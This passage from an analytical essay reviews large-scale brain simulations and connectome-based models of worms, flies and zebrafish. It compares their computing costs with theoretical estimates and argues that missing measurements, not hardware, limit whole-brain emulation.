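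Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, found more direct evidence that communication affects simulation speed. They compared a network wired according to brain scans with an artificial one in which each small region connected only to two neighbours. Both had 15 billion neurons with 100 synapses per neuron and ran on 1,000 GPUs, but the artificial network ran much faster.

Programmers can save memory by not storing the synapses. Feng and colleagues generate each neuron's connections from a random-number seed, and regenerate the same connections whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original. Izhikevich's earlier brain-scale simulation used a similar method. The method works only if the connections are drawn at random and never change. No seed will reproduce the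 wiring of a particular person's brain, and if learning changes the synapses, their current strengths must be stored. A brute-force simulation of a real brain would therefore need the memory that these record-setting runs save.

### From a mouse hemisphere to a cat cortex

IBM's Almaden Research Center ran the first well-known series of large brain simulations. Modha (2007), in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*, announced a simulation on the scale of one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, with about 8 million neurons. It ran on 4,096 processors and, according to Lu and colleagues, took 10 seconds to simulate one second at an average firing rate of 1 Hz. Its real-time factor, the ratio of computer time to simulated time, was therefore 10, meaning it ran ten times slower than a real brain.

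The cat-scale simulation of 2009 had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses. It used 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. Its real-time factor was 643 per hertz of average firing rate, so at the 19.1 Hz that Lu and colleagues list for it, one second of brain activity would have taken more than three hours to simulate. This run prompted the New Atlantis essay. Unlike IBM's earlier networks, which were wired completely at random, this one followed anatomical data from cats, but the program still generated the individual synapses statistically.

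In 2013 the record passed to Japan's K computer, which used 82,944 nodes and took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion spiking neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. The run was a benchmark of the NEST simulation software, and the network had statistically generated connections and performed no task. A later team used fewer nodes of the same computer to simulate 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, taking 322 seconds for each simulated second. Each node did about twenty times as much simulation per second of running time, measured as synapses multiplied by simulated time. Some of the gain may come from differences between the two networks, but better software can evidently make a large difference on the same hardware.

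Neuron count alone is a poor measure of these simulations. Another team used the K computer to simulate a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which have only about 85 synapses each, according to Lu and colleagues. IBM also ran a network of 65 billion neurons, but it had 16 trillion synapses, about as many as a macaque monkey's cortex. Lu and colleagues say the earlier simulations of billions of neurons had no brain functions.

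### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Blue Brain, which began in July 2005, simulated less tissue in more detail. Its researchers used an IBM Blue Gene computer to simulate the rat cortical column on which Bostrom based his 2005 extrapolation, drawing mainly on data from about 15,000 experiments. Many of those experiments measured the properties of cells, and the team used these measurements to reconstruct the tissue rather than tracing every synapse in one particular rat. The simulation was a tool for studying a piece of cortex, and it had no body to control or behaviour of its own to test.

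The Human Brain Project, a European programme launched in 2013, built partly on Blue Brain and had much wider aims. For whole-brain simulations, it relied mainly on The Virtual Brain, software that represents the average activity of populations of neurons. Such a model can use scans of a person's long-distance brain connections, but it does not represent individual neurons. It needs little computing power compared with the runs described here. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that earlier attempts such as the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat" despite considerable government funding. The project did not produce a simulation of a human brain, so the criticism is fair in that respect, but its software and data remain in use.

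### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex at SC25, a supercomputing conference. The model has between 9 and 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. It has far fewer neurons and synapses than IBM's cat-scale network, but it models each neuron in much more detail. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, told GeekWire that the program represents a neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. It calculates the voltage in each one.

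The full model ran on almost all of Fugaku and took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov said that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The simulated neurons are still simplified. Neulite's *Publication* page, written by the simulator's developers, identifies them as "perisomatic" models. In such models, the active ion channels are at the cell body and the dendrites conduct passively, so the neurons would not produce the dendritic spikes that Dettmers considered so important.

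Only part of the model's wiring was measured. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The connection atlas records only how strongly brain regions project to one another, so software had to generate the individual synapses. The model also performed no task, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state. Arkhipov listed missing features, including changes in the connections, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input.

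He also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Whether it fits depends on memory, not speed. With 600 times as many neurons and the same efficiency, the real-time factor would be about 19,000, so each simulated second would take more than five hours.

### Networks the size of a human brain

The best-documented simulation of a human-sized brain comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Each second of simulated activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired at an average of 7 Hz, 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz.

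Lu and colleagues allowed an average of 1,000 incoming connections for each neuron in the cortex and 100 for each in the cerebellum. Those averages give about 24 trillion connections, half the published number of synapses. The team may have counted two types of receptor at each connection, since the model has two types for excitatory signals and two for inhibitory ones. Either way, the model's cortex is thinly connected, and the team acknowledges that a human neuron can have as many as 10,000 synapses.

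The wiring came from MRI scans of one of the researchers. The scans show how much grey matter is in each block of brain a few millimetres across, and which blocks are probably connected by fibres. The program turned this into probabilities and drew the individual connections at random. Since MRI cannot measure the strengths of synapses, the team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched those recorded from the same person's brain. They did this on a smaller network of 200 million neurons, estimating a distribution of strengths for each type of neuron in each block, and then drew the large network's values from those distributions. In the resting state, the simulated and recorded signals had a high average correlation of 0.93, but the model had been adjusted to fit the recordings.

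This is also the only one of the large runs with anything like a task. The same researcher lay in a scanner, looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant each one was. Because the simulation could not take the pictures as input, the team worked out what current to inject into its primary visual area so that this area's signals matched the ones recorded in the scanner. They let the activity spread through the rest of the simulated brain and used a statistical model, trained on the real brain's activity, to predict the ratings. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.575, accounting for about a third of the variation.

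That result is weaker evidence of brain function than it might appear, because the real brain had already processed the pictures and the simulation's input contained that brain's response. To find out what the simulation contributed, one would want to know how well the recorded visual signals alone predict the ratings. The simulated brain didn't choose a rating or learn from the pictures.

Numerical error is another concern. Lu and colleagues compared time steps of one millisecond with steps a thousand times shorter and found that the voltages differed by about 5 percent over one second. They considered this difference acceptable for matching brain scans, which record one image every 0.8 seconds. But an emulation would have to run for much longer than a second, and the errors tend to grow in longer simulations.

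A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and its partners intend to simulate a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of the human cortex, on JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer (one that can perform about 10^18 FLOP/s). Tangermann reported that the team had already demonstrated such a network on JUPITER, but Golosio and colleagues give these numbers as a prediction. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To predict how much memory larger networks would need, they had four processors each build its share of a network without running it.

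The predicted network's 10^14 connections may be less than a third of the number in the human cortex, since Golosio and colleagues equate 3.5 × 10^13 with about 10 percent. The connections in the Leonardo run were entirely random, and the network had no task. The group also ran a more realistic model of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 V100s, at a real-time factor of about 15.

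The newest and largest run is CerebroSim, from Sun Yat-sen University in China. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have 2.7 petabytes of memory, close to the total calculated above.

As at Fudan, the wiring came from probabilities based on MRI scans. The strengths and delays of the synapses were set at random, and the strengths never changed. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they did not think biologists knew enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. They simulated resting activity in a normal brain and in one with epilepsy, and displayed the firing of 5,638 neurons from each. The normal network fired more steadily, as expected, but this comparison of firing patterns does not test whether the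 simulation can do anything a brain does. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Spiking neurons | 147,456 processors | 643 per Hz of firing |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Spiking neurons | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
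| Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Spiking neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9–10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | up to 32 |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4 million | 24 billion | Spiking neurons | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking neurons | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not given |

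### How many operations a synapse really takes

The Fudan run allows a comparison with the theoretical estimates, because Lu and colleagues give the rated speed of their computer, 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s, as well as the real-time factor. At the lowest firing rate, the calculation is:

1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s × 65 seconds = 8.2 × 10^18 operations available per simulated second

8.2 × 10^18 ÷ 4.78 × 10^13 synapses = about 170,000 per synapse

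At 7 spikes a second, that is about 25,000 operations for each spike arriving at a synapse. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100.

Most of this capacity went unused. Each GPU was rated at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. It ran fastest when calculating the currents at synapses, reaching 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than 2 percent of its rating. When adding up spikes from neurons on the same GPU, it reached 2.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, about 0.024 percent of its rating. If every GPU had run at its fastest measured rate throughout, the simulation would have performed about 2,900 operations per synapse per simulated second, or about 400 per spike. The true number must be lower, and some of those operations updated neurons that had received no spikes.

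The theoretical estimates are not far off as counts of arithmetic operations. The upper limit for the whole network is 1.4 × 10^17 operations per simulated second, close to Bostrom's 10^17 and well below Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18. The network has fewer synapses than either estimate assumes, though, so the agreement is partly luck. The theoretical estimates also leave out how little of a computer's rated speed a brain simulation can use.

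This better justifies the factor of ten to a hundred. To run the Fudan network in real time at the same efficiency, a computer would need a rated speed of 8.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 82 times Bostrom's estimate. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses need about nine times the hardware, which would raise the required speed to about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or more than 700 times Bostrom's estimate. Both figures assume that a larger machine would speed up communication as much as arithmetic, which is optimistic.

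CerebroSim was no more efficient. It sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1 percent of its nodes' combined rating of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The mouse cortex simulation gives a similar check on more detailed models. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for that run. If the real-time factor of 32 applies to the same run, the simulation took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations per simulated second, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. That is close to the 2 × 10^10 needed by the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cortical neuron. Scaling up to 86 billion neurons gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is again probably too high because many of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells. But Fugaku, too, was running at less than 2 percent of its rated speed. A computer with that efficiency would need a rated speed of about 10^23 FLOP/s.

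### The size of a brain

Tangermann quotes Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, as telling New Scientist that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but "can't make simulations of the brain". This distinction applies to every run in the table. Each has roughly the right number of parts, but nobody knows which neuron connects to which in the brain it is meant to simulate. Two people whose MRI scans gave the same connection probabilities would get statistically identical networks, though their memories and skills might be entirely different.

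Arkhipov made a similar point about the mouse cortex. He expected detailed simulations of monkey-sized brains to be technically feasible soon, but cautioned that running a model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

Large networks could still be scientifically useful. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, argues that they can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". If size alone produced some property of brain activity, a random network of the right size might show it. That would be far from enough to support the claim about AI, because a network can fire at realistic rates and still be unable to recognise a face, just as random letters can match the letter frequencies of English without forming sentences.

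None of these runs meets the conditions of the brute-force argument, so they do not refute it. They all lack measured wiring, and the human-sized ones also cannot learn. Their failure to think is therefore not evidence of what a faithful copy would do. The runs do show that it is possible to have enough computing power for a human-sized network and still lack the other requirements.

### Which thresholds computers have passed

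The surplus factor is a computer's speed divided by an estimate of the brain's computing power. The table gives it for a standard exascale machine and for LineShine, first at its rated speed of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and then at the speed CerebroSim achieved. The last column shows an illustrative AI cluster of 100,000 chips like the V100. The 10^22 estimate is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology, level 5 in their list.

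| Estimate of the brain's computing power | Exascale machine, 10^18 | LineShine, rated | LineShine, achieved | 100,000 V100s, 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec, functional) | 10,000 | 27,000 | 240 | 100,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, functional) | 1,000 | 2,700 | 24 | 10,000 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom, every neuron) | 10 | 27 | 0.24 | 100 |
| 10^18 (Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.024 | 10 |
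| 10^22 (Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology) | 0.0001 | 0.00027 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

The last column makes the AI cluster look more capable of brain simulation than it is. Manufacturers rate AI chips at low precision, with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, whereas LineShine's rating is for 64-bit numbers. A V100 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large blocks of 16-bit numbers, and less than a tenth of that with 64-bit ones. Low precision may be good enough for the strength of a synapse, which Carlsmith thought would fit into 8 bits. It is riskier for a voltage that the program changes by tiny amounts thousands of times a second, because rounding can wipe out the changes. AI chips also get their speed from dense, regular calculations, but spikes are sparse and irregular.

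Whether the threshold has been passed therefore depends on which estimate and which measure of computer speed we use. Computers passed the functional versions long ago, and LineShine exceeds Moravec's figure more than a hundredfold even at the speed it achieved in practice. But those estimates assume efficient software that a brute-force project does not have. At their rated speeds, the best supercomputers are ten to a hundred times faster than Bostrom's estimate for simulating every neuron requires. At the speed CerebroSim achieved, however, LineShine is four times too slow. Of the computers considered here, only the illustrative AI cluster, running at low precision, exceeds the 2008 spiking estimate at least tenfold, and even that cluster is a thousand times too slow for electrophysiology.

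Fudan's simulation ran 65 times slower than real time. At that speed, researchers could still test a copy of an adult brain, but raising a generic brain through twenty simulated years would take 1,300 real ones.

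## Tests on small brains, where computing power is plentiful

Computers have passed the threshold much more clearly for small animals than for humans. A single desktop graphics card can do far more arithmetic than a simple simulation of a worm's nervous system needs, and neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of both the worm and the fruit fly. If ten to a hundred times the necessary computing power were enough to make brute-force simulation practical, it should already have worked on these animals.

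### The surplus for a worm and a fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, or *C. elegans*, is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (electrical synapses) and 2,000 junctions with muscles for the worm. An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

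The table divides the RTX 4090 graphics card's 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s by three estimates of the computing power needed to simulate each animal's brain. One counts ten operations per connection every millisecond, the method behind most of Sandberg and Bostrom's figures. Another uses 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, the top of the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse. The highest assumes that every neuron needs its own copy of the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a large cortical cell.

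| Method | Worm needs | Worm surplus | Fly needs | Fly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten operations per connection per millisecond | 8 × 10^7 | 1 million | 5 × 10^11 | 170 |
| 4 million FLOP/s per neuron | 1.2 × 10^9 | 70,000 | 5.6 × 10^11 | 150 |
| A deep network for each neuron | 6 × 10^12 | 14 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 0.03 |

The available computing power is therefore more than ten times what a worm simulation needs, even with a very computationally demanding model of each neuron. The same is true for the fly only if simpler neuron models are good enough.

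The fly's surplus can be much larger than the table shows if the simulated neurons are simple. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from the brain's oxygen consumption that the fly's neurons can average at most about 4 spikes per second. At that rate, if a program uses one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse, and 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, as in Izhikevich's model, the simulation needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s and the surplus is about 40,000-fold. If the card ran at only 2 percent of its rated speed, as the supercomputers did, the surplus would still be about 800-fold.

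The website version of the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives a less favourable figure for a mouse brain: 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 50 to 100 times the figure in the report itself. At that rate per neuron, the fly's surplus is only a factor of 4 to 8. But the mouse rate overstates what a fly needs, because a neuron in the mouse cortex has about 4,400 synapses and a fly neuron has about 360, by the report's counts.

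The surplus of computing power for simulating the worm is also decades old. The $94 million computer that the US government ordered in 1997 was about 40,000 times faster than the simulation requires by the table's least demanding method, and the worm's wiring diagram was already eleven years old by then.

### From a wiring diagram to a digital worm

White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. They had tried to use a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory. Their map combined slices from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male), so it did not describe any single worm.

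In 2019 Cook and colleagues produced new maps for both sexes and estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of slices it spans. Researchers have now mapped all or most of the brain in about ten worms, including some at earlier stages of development.

The best-known attempt to simulate an animal from this wiring is OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011. It connects simulated neurons to a simulated body with muscles, and the simulated worm can crawl. However, in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm cannot react to what it touches or smells. OpenWorm's developers have yet to reproduce a real worm's ability to follow chemical gradients, find its preferred temperature or learn to associate smells with food.

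Zhao and colleagues' 2024 model, BAAIWorm, does feed sensory information back to the neurons. It has 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. But wiring supplied only part of the model, and Zhao and colleagues had to fit the rest. They checked five neurons against electrical recordings and used those five to set the parameters of the others. They then used an optimisation program to adjust the synapses until the correlations between simulated neurons resembled those in a living worm. The model covers less than half of the nervous system and one kind of behaviour.

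### What the worm's wiring leaves out

An electron microscope shows a synapse's location and size, but very little about the molecules that determine its effect. Modellers therefore have to infer whether the synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly. Mistaking excitation for inhibition can make a simulated neuron suppress a movement that it should start.

Modellers also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons seem to pass on signals that rise and fall smoothly, rather than firing spikes. To measure these signals precisely, an experimenter has to immobilise the worm, cut through its outer layer and record from one or a few cells at a time. Few such recordings exist, so OpenWorm borrows many of its ion-channel parameters from other species.

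Some signals between neurons travel outside synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift away from the cell that releases them and affect distant neurons, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while recording activity in the rest of the worm's head. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, they found that signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, partly because of signalling outside synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

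Up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can also differ between two hermaphrodite worms of the same age. If such worms behave alike, many of those connections may be unimportant, which would make a generic worm easier to simulate. Alternatively, each worm's synaptic strengths may compensate for its particular wiring. Combining one worm's wiring with strengths measured in another could then produce a nervous system that would not work in any animal.

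Recordings of the whole nervous system would help modellers choose between possible parameters, but the existing ones are short and incomplete, and faster computers would not supply the missing data. In one of the larger datasets, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Errors shrank as the researchers added data, and from that trend they estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

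### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has provided better results. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a spiking model with 127,400 neurons. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. When one fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to:

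voltage change = number of synapses × sign × W

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. The sign is positive if the neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. It is inferred from the neuron's neurotransmitter, which software predicts from electron microscope images. W is the effect of a single synapse, and the model uses the same value for every synapse.

W was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with.

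To check whether the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights while keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in 1 of 100 simulations with shuffled wiring.

They then compared the model with living flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that eight would activate MN9. It was less accurate about which types a fly needs in order to feed. Experiments had found five to be necessary, but only three of those reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent when silenced in the model.

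In a broader test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the flies extended their proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. Four of the 95 types that it had predicted would do nothing also caused it. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent, but predicting "no" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time, because most neurons have nothing to do with feeding. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that caused the response, with only one false alarm. The result also depends on how fast the simulated neurons are made to fire. At 200 spikes per second instead of 50, there were five more false alarms.

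The model also correctly predicted that a poorly understood group of taste neurons would discourage flies from eating weak sugar solutions but not strong ones. The team then tested grooming by stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the simulated antennae, which activated a small set of neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal cleaning. This test was more independent because the team had set W using the feeding circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, count 164 experimental predictions, of which 91 percent were correct.

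Two of the failures show what the model lacks. Neurons called Phantom trigger feeding in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second type of neuron, which inhibits a third type that activates MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom triggers feeding by stopping the second type from inhibiting the third. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so the second type isn't inhibiting the third to begin with. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea cells need for processing neuropeptides, flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptide signaling, which the fly model lacks, as the worm models did.

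### Filling in unknown values by training

Using one value of W for the whole brain avoids measuring millions of synaptic strengths. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) instead estimated some of these strengths for the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They modelled about 45,000 neurons, with connections taken from electron microscopy, and trained the network to compute the direction and speed of movement in film clips. Training adjusted the properties of each type of neuron and the strength of each type of connection, but did not change the wiring.

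The researchers had not trained individual neurons to behave like those in a fly, but many did. Two types called T4 and T5, for example, came to respond most strongly to movement in particular directions, as they do in living flies. This match depended strongly on having the right wiring and the right sign, excitatory or inhibitory, for each connection.

Surplus computing power can partly make up for missing measurements, because training involves running a network many times and adjusting it after each error. But training a network on a task requires knowing what the network does. Neuroscientists already knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, whereas a brute-force project is supposed to work without such knowledge. Training on recorded activity avoids choosing a task, but many different sets of parameters can fit the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want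 experiments that activate or silence particular neurons and measure the effects. Doing this for every neuron in the worm, as Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023, would take thousands of hours.

### The embodied flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

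Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes the work as a combination of existing models.

| Part of the demonstration | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' spiking model |
| Visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained network |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a physical model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
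| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate the walking of real flies |
| Effect of brain signals on the body | A few neurons, with settings chosen by hand |

The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust collects on the fly, for example, the program activates touch-sensitive neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the connectome to neurons known to trigger grooming, which switch on a grooming movement in the body. Two other neurons control steering, another sets walking speed, and activity in MN9 again represents feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon Systems calls the visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

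The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the virtual fly's behavior comes mostly from its body model. That model already contains the walking movements, so even noisy or badly timed brain signals would produce neat steps. With a random number generator in place of the brain, the simulation might still look like a fly. The setting was also simple, with one obvious thing to do at each moment. The foundation, which supports research on brain emulation, argues that a proper test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly, instead of checking whether the virtual fly reaches its food.

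The video added to the confusion. It showed a cloud of flashing dots in the shape of a fly's brain beside the walking fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the dots were captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". According to the Carboncopies Foundation, the flashes came from the visual network, not from the model that controlled the body. Futurism also reported that the brain model had predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That percentage matches Shiu and colleagues' proboscis test, which used living flies and did not measure how well a virtual fly walks.

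These criticisms are right about walking, but they do less to weaken the claim that the connectome helps to choose between grooming and feeding, because Shiu and colleagues had already tested those pathways without a body. Running the demonstration with shuffled wiring would show how much the connectome contributes. Eon Systems does not report such a test in its account, though it does say that the results do not prove structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

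More demonstrations followed the release of a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which earlier brain models lacked. Programmers connected it to video games, including Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose code he could find. Most did not use the connectome to get from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, the behaviour came mainly from a flexible program trained on top of the connectome. Mineault thinks including the nerve cord could make simulations much better, because modellers can now follow commands from the brain towards the muscles. But he says that simulating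 the complete loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### Wiring and activity from the same fish

Models of the worm and the fly usually combine wiring from one animal with activity from others. Researchers can get both from a single zebrafish larva. It has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so they can observe activity in most of its brain at once with a microscope.

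ZAPBench, a dataset that Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, contains about two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish. The fish, held by the head, watched moving patterns and flashes of light while electrodes detected its attempts to swim. The researchers also imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome to be finished about a year later. Modellers could then build a network from this fish's wiring and compare its activity with the recording, neuron by neuron.

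Even this dataset contains only roughly one image per second, about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. A neural network trained on the recordings, without any wiring data, predicted the next moment better than longer periods. Adding recordings from two other fish did not improve its predictions. That may mean individual brains differ too much for one fish's recordings to help predict another's activity, but one attempt is not enough to tell.

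A smaller zebrafish study supports the fly finding that crude model neurons can make correct predictions if they are wired correctly. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in part of one larva's brainstem that helps control its eyes. They built a very simple model, without spikes, in which the strength of a connection depended on its number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons responded to eye position in 20 other fish.

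### From feeding to years of learning

The worm is a clear counterexample to the claim that a ten- to hundredfold surplus of computing power makes brute-force simulation practical. Defenders of this claim could reply that few people have tried, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They could add that the worm is an awkward test because it relies so much on smooth signals and neuropeptides. Both points are fair reasons not to conclude that simulation can never work, but the claim about computing power still fails, because a faster computer would not provide the researchers or the missing measurements.

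The fly results support the idea that a fairly coarse level of detail can be enough, at least for predicting which neurons start feeding or grooming. The model also needs only a small fraction of a desktop graphics card's computing power. But feeding and grooming are unusually favourable cases. Evolution has fixed much of a fly's wiring, so a connectome from one fly can predict what happens in another. Mineault contrasts this with the mammalian cortex, where much of what the circuits do depends on learning.

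None of these tests covers that kind of learning. Asimov Press lists what any viable brain emulation must have, including wiring that changes with activity and the effects of hormones and similar influences, and notes that no existing model has everything on the list. The synapses in Shiu and colleagues' model never change, whereas real male flies remember being rejected by a female, and flies can recall how past fights ended. Genetically identical flies can also have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, which a copy of a particular fly ought to reproduce.

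We cannot yet test lifelong learning in a simulated fly brain because we lack learning rules accurate enough to keep the brain working as its synapses change. A card running at full efficiency has 170 times the computing power needed to simulate the brain in real time, so it could simulate a 50-day life in about seven hours. Predicting the response to a taste of sugar does not test the learning rules, and a simulation of a generic human brain would have to rely on them for twenty years.

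## The data a simulation of a human brain would need

Builders of the worm and fly models had plenty of computing power but too few measurements, and simulating a human brain would require far more measurements. A 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues divides the task into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from the results. After spending over a year interviewing experts and collecting data, they concluded that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms".

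### Recording, mapping and modelling

Modellers need recordings of brain activity to set values they cannot work out from the wiring, such as how strongly a synapse acts, and later to check whether the finished model behaves like the brain. Yet nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million of 70 million neurons. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and in tiny areas.

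Microscopes that image neurons lighting up as calcium enters them can follow many cells, but they usually take 1 to 30 images per second and miss individual spikes. Electrodes record every spike to the millisecond, but from a few thousand cells at most. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will prevent a complete recording of any mammal's brain activity for the foreseeable future. Researchers can take years to image the brain's wiring, though, because a dead brain keeps still.

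The website version of the report, also by Zanichelli and colleagues, describes the hardware the finished models would need. The lower figure for a mouse's computing power comes from the longer version.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Memory to run the model | 1–2 terabytes | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |
| Computing power in real time, FLOP/s | 10^14 to 10^16 | 10^19 |
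| Storage for the images behind the wiring map | 0.5–1 million terabytes | 1–2.8 billion terabytes |

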